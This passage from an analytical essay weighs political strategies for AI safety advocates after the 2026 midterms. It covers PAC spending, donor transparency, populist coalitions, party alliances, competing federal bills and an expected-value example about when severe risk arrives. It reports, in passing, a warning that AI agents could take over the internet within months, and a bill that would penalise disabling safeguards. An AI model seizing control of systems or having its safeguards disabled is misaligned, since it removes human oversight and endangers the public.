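The Democratic arm spent more than twice as much as the Republican arm, but over four-fifths of its money went to the Bores race. Elsewhere, the Republican arm spent nearly twice as much. Public First Action also announced a $15 million project to support Republicans who had backed guardrails, starting with Hawley, Tom Cotton, Ashley Moody and Byron Donalds (Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans*).

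Public First did better with Democrats than with Republicans, several of whom lost, UA.News reports. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most Republicans in the closest races who had support from either AI network lost, so Leading the Future's Republicans had the same trouble. The national swing to the Democrats explains both results more simply than anything the committees did, so Public First's results are little evidence of which of its arms campaigned better.

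One Florida race shows how separate arms can keep an issue from dividing along party lines. Defending Our Values spent $857,426 supporting the Republican Scott Singer, while Leading the Future had spent more than $300,000 in the primaries on Jared Moskowitz, the Democrat who beat him. Voters could not have told from this spending which party favored AI rules. Both networks also promoted Donalds. NDTV Profit reports that he won the governorship after Leading the Future spent over $2 million on him, and that he came out in favor of state AI rules that the group's funders oppose.

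The two arms' main weakness is their shared source of money. As of April, the only donor Public First Action had disclosed was Anthropic, which gave $20 million (Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026)), and the law does not require the nonprofit to name the others. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* calls it a "dark money" vehicle and finds this ironic because the group wants AI companies to be more open. A Republican messenger funded by Anthropic has been easier to discredit since Trump began attacking the company's chief executive in September. Disclosing every donor would not remove that problem, but it would make it harder for opponents to present the funding as a secret.

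### Populists on the left and right

Advocates could also organize around distrust of AI companies instead of around a party. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Steve Bannon, Bernie Sanders, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck endorsed the same declaration on AI this spring. Its priorities included keeping humans in charge and holding AI companies accountable. Labor unions and a conservative think tank also signed it.

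*Can we use the populist sentiment as a force for good?*, a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues for such a coalition. Its reasoning is that populism is growing whether or not advocates take part, so they should use it, and that "ideological discomfort is essential for a broad coalition". Other advocates worry that anti-elite language will attract the right and put off liberals, or give the issue a different partisan label.

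The coalition can also put off conservatives who favor business. Nathan Leamer, who helps run the advocacy arm of Leading the Future, compared Kremer to the man who led the storming of the Bastille. Leamer is an opponent, but Republicans who like free markets may share his reaction, and advocates need some of their votes.

Populists seem best at stopping things. They helped defeat the moratorium on state AI laws in 2025. Guardrails Alliance, a group that says it will oppose candidates backed by the AI industry, took a similar approach in the midterms, spending more than $1 million against a California Democrat, Jimmy Gomez, and a Montana Republican, Aaron Flint, both of whom lost (UA.News).

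Agreeing on a new law is harder because signers of the declaration may care most about different things, such as jobs, children, surveillance or religion. The Philadelphia Inquirer notes that the new allies do not necessarily share the safety movement's most extreme fears. The coalition is likely to hold together best on narrow questions where its members already agree. For example, Greg Casar, who leads the House Progressive Caucus, hopes to work with libertarian Republicans on surveillance, where the two groups cooperated before AI became an issue (Axios).

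### What a movement gains and loses in a party

The Democrats are the obvious party for an alliance because they will control Congress and are more critical of the AI industry. Senator Ed Markey, for example, has promised technology executives a large number of subpoenas (Miller and colleagues).

In *When Movements Anchor Parties* (2015), the political scientist Daniel Schlozman compared two movements that won a lasting place in a party, organized labor among Democrats and the Christian right among Republicans, with three that did not: the abolitionists after the Civil War, the Populists of the 1890s, and the movement against the Vietnam War. He argues that parties accept a movement when it offers votes, money or networks that they need and cannot easily get elsewhere. In return, the movement can reshape the party's priorities for decades. It also has to give up its broader aims for compromises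 and partial victories, a trade Schlozman thinks is worthwhile.

AI safety would be a weak partner by this standard. The movement has money, but much of it comes from one company. Few people vote on the issue, and advocates have nothing like the union locals or churches that turned out voters for the other two movements. Democratic leaders would lose little by putting AI safety behind health care or the cost of living. They could also ease most of their voters' worries about AI with rules on jobs, electricity prices and children.

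Labor's history shows both the benefits and the risks of allying with a party. A Democratic Congress gave most private-sector workers a protected right to organize in 1935. Republicans won Congress in 1946 and the next year restricted unions through the Taft–Hartley Act, with enough Democratic votes to override President Harry Truman's veto. Democrats regained Congress and kept the presidency in 1948, but did not repeal the act.

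Allying with a party can also make a movement dependent on it. In *Uneasy Alliances* (1999), Paul Frymer argued that Democrats could take Black voters for granted because Republicans made little effort to win them. Supporters may become less active once their party wins. Michael Heaney and Fabio Rojas found in *Party in the Street* (2015) that Democrats largely left the antiwar movement after Barack Obama's election, although the wars continued. AI safety advocates who helped elect a Democratic president in 2028 could likewise struggle to get supporters to press that president in 2029.

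British experience suggests how exposed a single-party network is to elections. The Conservative Environment Network fell from more than 130 MPs to 49 after the Conservatives' defeat in 2024, according to lgonza, who takes this as a sign of fragility. The network shrank because the party was reduced to 121 MPs. About 37% of Conservative MPs belonged to the network at its peak, and about 40% did after the defeat.

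Advocates could end up allied with Democrats without choosing to. If mostly Democrats sponsor their bills and defend those bills against Trump, advocates will spend more time and money on Democrats, and Republicans will notice.

### The choice in January 2027

The new Congress makes the choice more urgent, although no AI bill can become law before 2029 without some Republican support. The table compares what each strategy could plausibly achieve by the end of 2028.

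| Strategy | Possible gains by the end of 2028 | Main risk after a change of power |
|---|---|---|
| Strict nonpartisanship | Expert help with a bill both parties can support; published federal test results | Advocates keep their access but may have won little |
| Separate work in each party | Republican votes in the Senate; a better chance of Trump's signature; influence in both presidential primaries | Opponents use the shared donors to discredit the Republican side |
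| Alliance with Democrats | Subpoenas and hearings; stricter bills through the House, ready for a Democratic president | Republicans repeal the rules or stop enforcing them |
| Coalition with populists | Defeat of preemption; laws on liability and children's safety | The partners want different rules once they have to write them |

A group choosing which bill to promote in January could back one modeled on the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, or it could back the Human Control Over AI Act, which Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, reportedly plans to introduce. Khanna's bill would forbid models that can improve themselves until federal guardrails are in place, and would impose criminal penalties on company employees who disable safeguards, according to Crowell & Moring.

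Khanna's bill would do more than the FRONTIER Act if it became law, but it has almost no chance before 2029 because Trump opposes even mandatory testing. In 2027, it would be useful for preparing Democrats to act later and perhaps for making the FRONTIER Act look moderate. The FRONTIER Act would need Republican votes and Trump's consent, and separate Republican messengers are better placed than Democratic allies to seek them. The act's supporters might also have to accept limits on state laws.

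Congress could put either bill's less controversial parts into legislation that the president wants, such as the annual defense bill. In January 2021, Congress overrode Trump's veto of the defense bill, the only override of his first term. But the added provisions would still need votes from both parties, and supporters of preemption can add their own provisions to the same legislation.

The choice depends partly on when the danger arises, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a bipartisan campaign has a 40% chance of producing a modest law by 2028 that reduces severe risk from then on by 20%. Its expected benefit is an 8% reduction in the risk that arises from 2028 on (0.4 × 0.2). Suppose an alliance with Democrats produces no law before 2029, but then has a 40% chance of producing a strict one that reduces later risk by 50%. Its expected benefit is a 20% reduction in the risk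 that arises after the law passes (0.4 × 0.5).

The alliance does better only if more than 40% of the risk comes after the strict law passes, since 20% of 40% is 8%. If Republicans also have a 50% chance of repealing the strict law before the danger arrives, its expected benefit falls to 10%, and more than 80% of the risk would have to come later. The example leaves out how a modest law might affect the chances of passing a strict one. It might help by building up the agencies that would enforce the strict law, or hurt by letting politicians say they had dealt with the problem.

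How soon people expect severe risk therefore matters more than any other assumption. Amodei warned in September that AI agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. If he is right, even a law passed in 2027 might come too late, and advocates would do the most good by influencing what the Trump administration and the companies do now. Conservative messengers would then help more than subpoenas from Democrats, although Humans First's lack of access to the White House suggests that advocates have not yet found the right messengers.

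If severe risk is more likely between 2029 and the mid-2030s, the next president matters most. Advocates would want allies in both parties' primaries in 2028, because either party could win. Working only with Democrats would mean relying on them to win. It could still make sense if advocates thought Republicans would nominate an opponent of AI rules regardless of what advocates did.

If the danger is decades away, lasting support matters more than an early law, because power will change hands several times. The case for nonpartisanship is strongest then, as long as party leaders have not already divided voters on the issue.

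The choice between nonpartisanship and alliance with a party also depends on whether Trump would sign anything binding. If he will not, neither a bipartisan bill nor a Democratic one will become law before 2029, and the bipartisan effort is worthwhile only if it keeps Republicans open to supporting a later bill. Advocates will probably learn more early in 2027, when Jay Clayton's Super Intelligence Force is due to recommend policy and the companies have to show what they have done under the White House accord.

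Different organizations can pursue different strategies at once. Democratic committees can investigate AI companies while Republican groups look for Senate votes and policy experts advise both. The First Step Act benefited from a similar division of labor. This division is harder to maintain when the same donors fund all of it, because the Republican groups can lose their credibility if the Democratic groups attack Republicans.
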